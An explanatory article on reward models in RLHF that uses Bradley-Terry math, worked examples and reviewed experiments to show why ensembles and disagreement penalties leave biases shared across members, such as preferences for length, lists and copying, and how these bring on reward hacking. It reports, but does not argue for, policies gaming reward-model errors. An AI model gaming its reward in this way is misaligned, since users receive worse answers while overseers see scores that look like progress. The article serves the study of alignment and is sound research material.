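# Biases that reward models inherit from preference data, and why ensembles do not remove them

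## How reward models learn from comparisons, and where their errors come from

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers need one because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then replace human judgements. A language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant.

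A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality, and a policy trained against it will find the places where it is wrong. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward from these errors without giving better answers. One popular defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging, in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Some mistakes do differ between models, but others come from the comparisons, and every model trained on those comparisons will make them.

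### From comparisons to scores

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label showing which answer the labeller, a person or an AI model, preferred. The record usually doesn't include the reason for the choice.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

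$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Conversely, if labellers prefer one answer with probability $p$, the matching score gap is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

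Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss is the average over all records of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

which is close to zero when the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and grows when the order is wrong. Quality appears nowhere in this formula. Any feature of an answer that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it makes the answer better.

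The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. This complicates ensembles, because members can settle on different constants. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task to study ensembles. They addressed this problem by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

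### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$, in which the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) expresses this as a reweighting of the policy's answers. Ignoring ties, an answer that scores higher than a fraction $U$ of what the policy would write becomes $nU^{n-1}$ times as likely. With $n = 16$, a top-scoring answer becomes sixteen times as likely, and a median answer becomes about two thousand times less likely.

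The other main use is to train the policy itself. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The best possible policy has a closed form:

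$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what the training aims at. For any two answers, the odds between them equal the starting odds times $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their scores. Since $\beta$ is often well below 1, small differences in score can become large differences in behaviour.

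### What averaging removes

Suppose that an answer has a true value $r^*(x,y)$, leaving open for the moment what makes it true. The score from member $m$ of an ensemble then splits into

$$r_m = r^* + b + e_m.$$

The shared error $b$ is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many retrained models. The individual error $e_m$ is member $m$'s deviation from that average, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

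Individual errors can still be correlated, for instance because the members started from one pretrained checkpoint. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. The square of a sum of $M$ errors contains $M$ variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

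The expected squared error of the ensemble's score is therefore

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

Adding members shrinks only the last term. With $\rho = 0$, five members reduce the variance to a fifth of a single member's. With $\rho = 0.5$, they reduce it to 60%, and no number of members can bring it below 50%. The term $b^2$ does not depend on $M$, so adding members does not reduce the shared error.

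Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the same variance formula and convert it into an effective ensemble size, $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. In their audit of learned evaluators from three model families, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5. That figure may be too low because they measured each evaluator's error against another learned model. They prove that noise in this reference model enters every measured error equally, so it looks like an error the evaluators share.

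### What disagreement can detect

Many methods average the members' scores and also lower an answer's score when the members disagree about it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes the usual one. The mean across members is the score, the standard deviation is the uncertainty, and a cautious score is the mean minus some multiple of the standard deviation. This is the kind of uncertainty that comes from having too few comparisons.

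Against a shared error the penalty does nothing, and one line of algebra is enough to see it. Subtract the ensemble mean from any member's score:

$$r_m - \bar r = e_m - \bar e.$$

Both $r^*$ and $b$ cancel. The expected variance across members is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which gets smaller as the members' errors become more alike, so an answer that all members overrate by the same amount receives no penalty for that error. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble also fails, because that score still contains $b$.

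Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the ensemble members' scores can reveal an error they all share. Adding any function $h$ of the answer to the true value and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged. Each member can therefore give the same scores whether long answers really are better or labellers merely lean towards them, and only evidence about quality from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

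Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that estimates of this kind generally leave out bias. In their example, an ensemble of small networks tries to fit a curve that is very steep in one region. Regularisation, which favours simple functions, keeps all the networks from following the curve there. Because they make similar errors, the estimated model uncertainty stays low where the fit is worst.

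In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models simulate survey respondents in 12 countries and compared their answers with real survey results. Of the variance in the models' errors, 58% was shared. Zerhoudi then estimated the constant part of the shared error from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, but the disagreement among the models did not change. The same arithmetic applies to reward models, although the study did not test them.

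Disagreement is still worth measuring because it reflects some errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) sorts held-out comparisons by how much five preference models (which score pairs directly instead of single answers) disagreed about them. The ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is therefore a moderate warning sign, but the ensemble can still be wrong when its members mostly agree.

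### A worked example

Take pairs of answers that are equally good, one longer than the other, and suppose that labellers pick the longer one 60% of the time. Let $d$ be the score gap in favour of length. The expected loss is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(d) - 0.4\log\sigma(-d),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, so $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. A reward model that fits the data perfectly gives length a bonus of 0.405. The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, will not flag this. On these pairs the model with the bonus predicts 60% of the labels correctly, and a model without it would manage 50%.

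Suppose each member's score gap also carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five members cuts the noise to $0.5/\sqrt5 \approx 0.22$ but leaves the bonus at 0.405. A single member would score the shorter answer higher in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for the ensemble. By this measure, the ensemble is more consistently biased towards length than its members, because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes outweighed the bonus.

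Then train a policy against the averaged score, with $\beta = 0.1$. Leaving the remaining noise aside, the odds of the longer answer rise by a factor of

$$\exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58,$$

so a policy that started with an even split ends up writing the longer answer 98% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it would have ended at 60%, a copy of the labellers' own habit. Best-of-n gets to the same place by another route. If half of the policy's answers are long and all are equally good, best-of-6 returns a short one only when all six are short, which happens less than 2% of the time. Here the size of the bonus hardly matters, because any positive bonus decides a contest in which nothing else differs.

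Real answers are seldom equally good, so the bonus can favour a worse one. If the longer answer is worse by 0.3 on the same scale, the bonus still outweighs the defect by about 0.105, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the even split becomes 74% in favour of the worse answer.

More labels of the same kind reduce the variance of the fitted bonus but do not remove the bonus. With $N$ comparisons, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{0.24N}$, so a hundred comparisons give $0.405 \pm 0.20$ and ten thousand give $0.405 \pm 0.02$.

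Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same chain for a different cause, labellers whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. Their illustrative tilt is smaller, from 50% to 53%, and gives a bonus of 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, even that more than triples the odds. They also distinguish the tilt from correlation between labels, which is easily confused with it. Labels are correlated when labellers work in groups under common conditions, so 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes estimates less precise but does not change the average tilt, which remains even if every labeller works alone. Nobody has yet measured whether such stress effects occur in preference labelling, so their numbers illustrate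 the mechanism but do not estimate its size. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem on when a tilt in the labels towards agreement with the user reaches the reward.

### Four sources of error

Model variance is error that changes with the random seed or the sample of training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answer, their scores had a variance between 3 and 14. Some of this spread may be harmless, since the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores can differ between models without changing any ranking. Spread caused by sparse data is more troublesome. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) point out that an answer whose true score is 1 lower than another's still wins a single comparison about 27% of the time. If the dataset contains only that comparison, the worse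 answer can look better by chance. They prove that several methods that train the policy directly on preference data can be misled by such chance results, and that keeping the policy close to its starting point does not prevent this.

Ensemble members that differ only in their random seed all learn from the same chance errors in the labels, so averaging the members does not remove the effect of those errors. Training each member on its own sample of the data exposes some of this effect, and collecting more labels removes it. An ensemble that varies only the seed therefore understates model variance, which is the other part of the criticism by Jiménez and colleagues.

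Data-level bias is error that comes from the labels or from the choice of which answers to compare, so every model trained on that data learns it. The length bonus above is a simple example, in which the labels themselves favour longer answers. The choice of comparisons can have the same effect even when labellers don't care about length. If the better answers in a dataset also happen to be longer, length will still predict the label.

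Developers fine-tune a reward model from a pretrained language model, called its base model. A base-model effect is error that the reward model inherits from its base model and that differs between families of base models. If all members of an ensemble start from one base model, this error is part of $b$. If they come from several families, the error can differ between members, and averaging can then dilute it. Which errors are shared therefore depends partly on which models are in the ensemble.

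Shared extrapolation occurs when all the reward models in an ensemble make similar errors on answers unlike their training data, even though the labels don't show the mistaken preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that their ensembles missed certain reward hacks because training moved the policy's answers far from the reward models' training examples, where the models all erred in the same direction.

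A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from good labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They used the task's true reward to produce the labels, so the labels contained no human bias. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. But nearly all of the examples had the spoon in front of the face, where the distance to the mouth equals the signed distance (positive in front, negative behind). The model learned the signed distance, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored better than feeding. A robot trained on this reward succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward ranked the worse robot higher. This error is hard to separate from data-level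 bias, because comparisons with the spoon behind the head would probably have prevented it.

### Bias relative to what?

The discussion so far has assumed a true value $r^*$, and a reward model is biased only relative to a particular choice of $r^*$. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things one might want an AI system to follow, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Three candidates for $r^*$ matter most for reward models.

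One standard for judging a reward model's errors is the labellers' recorded choices. By that standard, the length bonus of 0.405 is not an error, because it reproduces what labellers do. Bias from skewed labels is then excluded by definition, leaving model variance, base-model effects and bad extrapolation as the sources of error. Calling the bonus a bias requires a standard other than the labellers' choices, which the example supplied by stipulating that the two answers were equally good.

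There is evidence that recorded choices can fall short of labellers' considered judgement, meaning what they would choose with time, attention and a clear idea of the question. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and then justify their choices. On some trials, the page replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This suggests that many such preferences are lightly held, although a missed swap does not show that the original choice was careless, and some participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts shifted more than they should have if the inconsistency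 were pure noise, and the shift had a systematic slant.

The third candidate is the interests of the people who will use the system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the preferences people reveal through their choices can be misinformed or harmful, so even an accurate record of them may not describe what benefits people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are evidence about people's values and should not be the target. On this view, the right bonus for length depends on the user. A student may need a long explanation that would waste a specialist's time, so a single bonus will be wrong for one of them.

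The choice of target also determines what an experimenter can measure. When answers can be checked exactly, as in arithmetic, the true value is available. Otherwise, researchers rely on another model's evaluation, and different models' evaluations can conflict. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' quality rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

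## Ensembles of reward models trained on the same preferences

Averaging reward models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and the usual way of building an ensemble does little to make them differ. Developers make several copies of one pretrained language model, identical except for a new final layer with random weights on each, and fine-tune them all on the same comparisons.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, using a different random half of the data for each member. They hoped that members would disagree where they had learned too little, so that labelling the most disputed comparisons would improve the ensemble faster than labelling random ones. But after 4,096 labels, ensembles trained on comparisons selected by disagreement were no more accurate than those trained on a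 random selection.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the ground truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, so they could compute the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, enough to account for about 13% of the variation in error. Even a correct variance estimate would not correlate perfectly with error, because the size of any single error is partly due to chance. Since the labels were sampled from the ground truth, biased labelling cannot explain the errors that disagreement did not predict. Gleave and Irving suspected that the cause was the shared pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it keeps a model close to its starting point, so members that share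 a starting point also stay close to each other.

### Five pretraining runs, 25 reward models

To test that suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The seed determined the initial weights and which part of a web corpus the model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which produced the 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combined five reward models, one from each pretraining run, and a fine-tune ensemble combined all five from a single run.

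The three tasks were TL;DR, in which the policy summarises Reddit posts; Helpfulness, in which it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation; and XSum/NLI, in which it summarises news articles. The reward models for TL;DR and Helpfulness were trained on pairwise comparisons. The reward for XSum/NLI measures whether the summary is consistent with the article, and its model was trained on single examples, each labelled for whether one passage follows from another.

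Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-$n$ on the first two tasks, with up to 64 summaries or 32 replies, and for reinforcement learning on all three. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They evaluated the results with two other models. One was a larger T5 reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same data as the ensembles. The other, used for the two comparison tasks, was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model not trained on the preference data. They prompted PaLM 2 to choose the better of two texts, showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority.

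The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The XL models for TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed about the answers that optimisation selects. When one XL model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 2.63, and models from different runs scored them 2.35, on a scale where a random summary averaged 0.67. Part of the picks' lead was therefore an error of the model that chose them, and models from the same run shared some of that error. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two models from the same run made the same choice 57% of the time, compared with 40% for models from different runs.

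Combining the scores recovered some of the loss. The table shows the share of prompts on which T5-XXL scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. The reward models are XL, and their scores are combined by taking the mean.

| Reward used for selection | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpfulness, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
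| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble cut failures by about a third, from 14.7% to 10%. The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. Pretrain ensembles ranged only from 88.3% to 90.0% across the four rules, with the plain mean highest. Cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest TL;DR models, where individual errors are probably larger.

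The benefit was much greater in reinforcement learning with small reward models and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting policy. On Helpfulness, lowering the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.025 reduced the policies' T5-XXL score from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single base-size reward model, a clear case of reward hacking. The score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tune ensemble, and only from 1.51 to 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble.

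PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single models. In reinforcement learning, however, its evaluations revealed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's did, and the win rates it gave fell as policies drifted. The win rates in the table come from the T5-XXL evaluator, which was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it evaluated and so was liable to reward some of the same mistakes.

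### The hacks that averaging left in place

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs and identified five changes that appeared under both the pretrain ensemble and its individual members. They detected lists with a text-matching rule and measured copying by the longest stretch of characters that a summary shared with the post.

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning | Training data |
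|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Lists rose to about 50% of answers | Lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| TL;DR | Summaries doubled in length | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Copied stretches doubled in length | Slight preference for copying |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter | No preference pairs |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries contained fewer numbers | No preference pairs |

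These five unanimous errors seem to have at least three different causes, so a unanimous error doesn't necessarily mean that the labels are biased.

The labels are a likely source of the biases toward length and copying. The data showed a small but visible preference for both, and the training setup could turn a small preference into a large effect. The summary experiment used a penalty weight of 0.01, so by the closed-form optimum in the previous section, each extra 0.05 of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 150. Labellers would produce that 0.05 difference if they picked the longer of two otherwise equal summaries 51.25% of the time. Copying also has a plausible human cause. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and got a model that merely copied opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues blamed labellers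 under time pressure, who had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Even here, the labels explain why the trained policy wrote longer summaries better than they explain how much longer the summaries became. The preferred summaries in the dataset were much shorter than those the policy wrote, so the comparisons contain little evidence about how people would judge summaries as long as the policy's. A slight preference for slightly longer summaries is a bias in the data, or perhaps good judgement if the longer ones covered more, but the reward models had to extrapolate beyond most of their examples to apply it to summaries twice as long.

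The factuality reward was not trained on preferences between summaries, so labellers' taste for brevity could not have entered that way. But a short summary without numbers has fewer chances to contradict the article, and even a perfect judge of consistency might well reward it. Because consistency is only part of what makes a summary good, neither better consistency labels nor more ensemble members would help. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, with little difference between the two kinds. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing less.

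### Do lists show shared extrapolation?

Favoring lists is the best candidate for an error that all members share but that doesn't appear to come from the labels. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, yet they made up at least half of the trained policy's output. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute such errors to shared extrapolation. Members trained on the same data disagree mostly near the boundary between answers they would accept and reject, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from that boundary.

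Equal frequencies are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the necessary bias is so small. The list experiment used a penalty weight of 0.05. Suppose the policy started with lists in 8% of its answers, as in the data. To reach 50%, the odds of a list must rise by a factor of $0.92/0.08 = 11.5$, which at the optimum takes an average bonus of

$$0.05 \times \ln 11.5 \approx 0.12.$$

A reward model would learn a bonus of 0.12 for lists from labellers who choose the answer with a list 53% of the time when all else is equal. If lists occurred independently in 8% of answers, about 15% of comparisons would pair an answer that has a list with one that doesn't. If labellers chose the list in 53% of those comparisons, lists would appear in 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, which both round to 8%. Distinguishing that gap from zero at two standard errors would take about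 7,500 comparisons. Raw frequencies could also hide the preference completely if answers with lists were slightly worse in other ways, because labellers who liked lists would then choose them about as often as answers without lists.

Lists rose to about 50% of answers with the ensemble and with three of its five members, so the error may not have been equally strong in all five. If the other two had given lists no bonus, the average bonus would have been three fifths as large, and the same formula would predict lists in about 27% of the ensemble's answers. The actual figure was about 50%, which suggests that the other two shared the error to some degree, though this is a rough inference from an idealised optimum.

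All the members were also T5 models pretrained on the same web corpus, so a bias common to that model family could have produced the same result in this experiment. Shared extrapolation is still the most natural explanation for the list result, but agreement among the members doesn't rule out a slight bias in the labels or an effect of the base model.

### Why synthetic labels gave a more hopeful answer

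Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-$n$. Their experiment replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled the training comparisons and later scored the policy. The reward models they tested were much smaller, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

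They compared the mean of the five scores with two cautious rules: the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 answers and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three improved on the final gold score of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold score, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on drift, with a weight of 0.01, to avoid over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy learn less.

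Disagreement among members was informative in this setting. With noisy labels, the variance among members rose about two and a half times when a policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy drifted towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this drift. This is good evidence that individual errors drive much of the over-optimisation when reward models are small and labels are noisy.

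This experiment is not evidence about biased labels, because its label noise was random. A random flip is as likely to hit a comparison won by the short answer as one won by the long answer, so the noise favours no feature. The experiment also treats whatever the gold model prefers as quality. The gold model learned from human preferences, and if it learned to favour length, a policy that wrote longer answers would have earned a higher gold score.

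Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, with an outside judge as a second check, and their results were less encouraging. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each penalty weight, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score over a single training run. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward available at that distance from its starting point.

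### Penalties on disagreement and their blind spot

Later work has put disagreement directly into the training objective. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* makes drift more expensive for answers whose scores vary between reward models. With $\hat R$ for the estimated reward and $\hat\sigma^2$ for its variance, the best policy under this rule has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\hat\sigma^2(x,y)}\right).$$

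The researchers trained 80 policies with the rule and 80 without it, using the small language model GPT-2, an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model as the ground truth. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting point was 29% without the rule and 5% with it, while the average reward did not differ significantly. The risk also fell in six other pairings of policies and reward sources, but there the training rewards came from an interval whose midpoint was by definition the true reward, so a shared error could not occur.

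The theory also excludes shared errors, because it assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise with mean zero. Any shared error $b$ becomes part of $\hat R$, and the rule can amplify it by giving more weight to scores on which the members agree, including scores that are wrong in the same way. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the length bonus of 0.405 from the earlier worked example, the odds of the longer of two equally good answers rise by a factor of 58 when both scores have variance $\hat\sigma^2 = 1$, as before. If the members agree more closely and both variances fall to 0.5, the factor becomes $58^2$, or about 3,300.

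Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean has a milder version of the same defect. Suppose each member adds a bonus for every unit of length, and the bonus has mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s$ across members. An answer $L$ units long then receives a cautious score of

$$\bar w L - k\,sL = (\bar w - ks)L.$$

Disagreement grows with length, but the score also keeps rising as long as $\bar w$ exceeds $ks$. If $\bar w$ is 0.405 and $s$ is 0.02, roughly the precision that 10,000 comparisons gave in the worked example, the penalty multiplier $k$ would have to exceed 20 before longer answers stopped gaining. The variance penalty of Coste and colleagues grows with the square of length, so the score must eventually fall. At their preferred weight of 0.5, it would start to fall in this example only after about 1,000 units.

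*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: ensembles of small output heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters, random dropout, and a Bayesian treatment of the final layer. No method was best in every case, and the pretrained model's size and initialization mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the underlying network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model. The ready-made reward models in the comparison had learned from about 26 million preference pairs. Ensemble members built on such a model may be more accurate, but they also start with whatever preferences those pairs contained.

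The comparison measured calibration, the match between predicted and observed probabilities, against preference labels. Like accuracy on held-out comparisons, this tests how well a model predicts labellers, but it cannot expose a bias in the labels. The study also did not train policies on the uncertain rewards, so it does not show which method best resists reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend directly estimating how far an answer lies from the training data. Such a method could lower the score of a summary twice as long as any ordinary training example, even when every ensemble member scores it highly. But it would not correct a preference for length within the range that the labels cover.

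### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five large reward models needs five times the memory and computation of one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single network. This works only because the members start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that averaging their weights also gives a good model. To vary the members, Ramé and colleagues changed the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started them from different checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run.

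On TL;DR, a policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. The same language model labelled the training comparisons and judged these contests, so any bias in its labels would have favoured the six-model policy. Averaging more models delayed the collapse in quality, as measured by a separate, larger reward model, but did not prevent it.

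Weight averaging does have an advantage over score averaging when labels contain random mistakes. After flipping 25% of the training labels, Ramé and colleagues found that the averaged network reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the average of the scores did, and did better on new kinds of summaries. They offer a simplified explanation. Suppose each training run learns to detect feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and its final layer rewards that feature only if the run detects it. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of $p_j$. Averaging the networks averages the detector and the final layer separately, and their product gives the feature a weight of

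$$p_j \times p_j = p_j^2.$$

A quirk that one run in ten learns, such as a detail that happens to fit some flipped labels, has a weight of 0.1 under score averaging and 0.01 under weight averaging. A preference for length that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full weight under both methods. If only half the runs learn to detect a subtler sign of quality, the weight of length relative to that sign is 2 to 1 under score averaging and 4 to 1 under weight averaging. In this simplified model, weight averaging therefore strengthens a bias that every run learns relative to features that only some runs learn.

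Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the averaged model probably will too. They suggest other methods, such as training that favours features whose value holds across different environments, or retraining the last layer. They also note that weight averaging produces only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure, and that it cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, which were the more useful ensemble members in the experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues.

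In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) argue that both approaches can remain vulnerable when the members share biases. Their alternative copies parts of one network into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data and merges them into a single reward model. One expert handles every input, to capture general preferences, while the others specialise. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, versions that used four or six specialists at a time generally got higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or an average of three.

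The gold scores still declined after their peak. All eight experts start from the same checkpoint and train on the same dataset, so the design gives them no differing data-level biases that could cancel out. The gold model was a 13-billion-parameter reward model that Fu and Xue trained on the same preference data, so any bias it learned from those labels would raise the gold score along with the reward.

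## The same preferences on different base models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still differ systematically if they start from different base models. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed cannot expose this effect, because all its members start from the same base model.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reward model's vocabulary is finite, so researchers can have it score every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for ten public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the possible answers numbered about 256,000 for each Gemma-based model and 128,000 for each Llama-based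 one. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. Its Gemma-based model gave the highest scores to variants of "Love", and its Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern holds beyond one question. They used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and the other communion, or relationships with other people ("family", "friendship"). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the median rank the ten models gave the words on each list.

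Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. If the models were just giving high scores to familiar words, the pattern would have been the same for both kinds of question, so the reversal suggests that the scores reflect what the words mean. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

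The results for a second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, were less consistent. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed in the same direction, so they may reflect the words more than the values.

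### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then examined the language models before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions later tuned to follow instructions.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Solving the closed-form optimum from the first section for the reward gives

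$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

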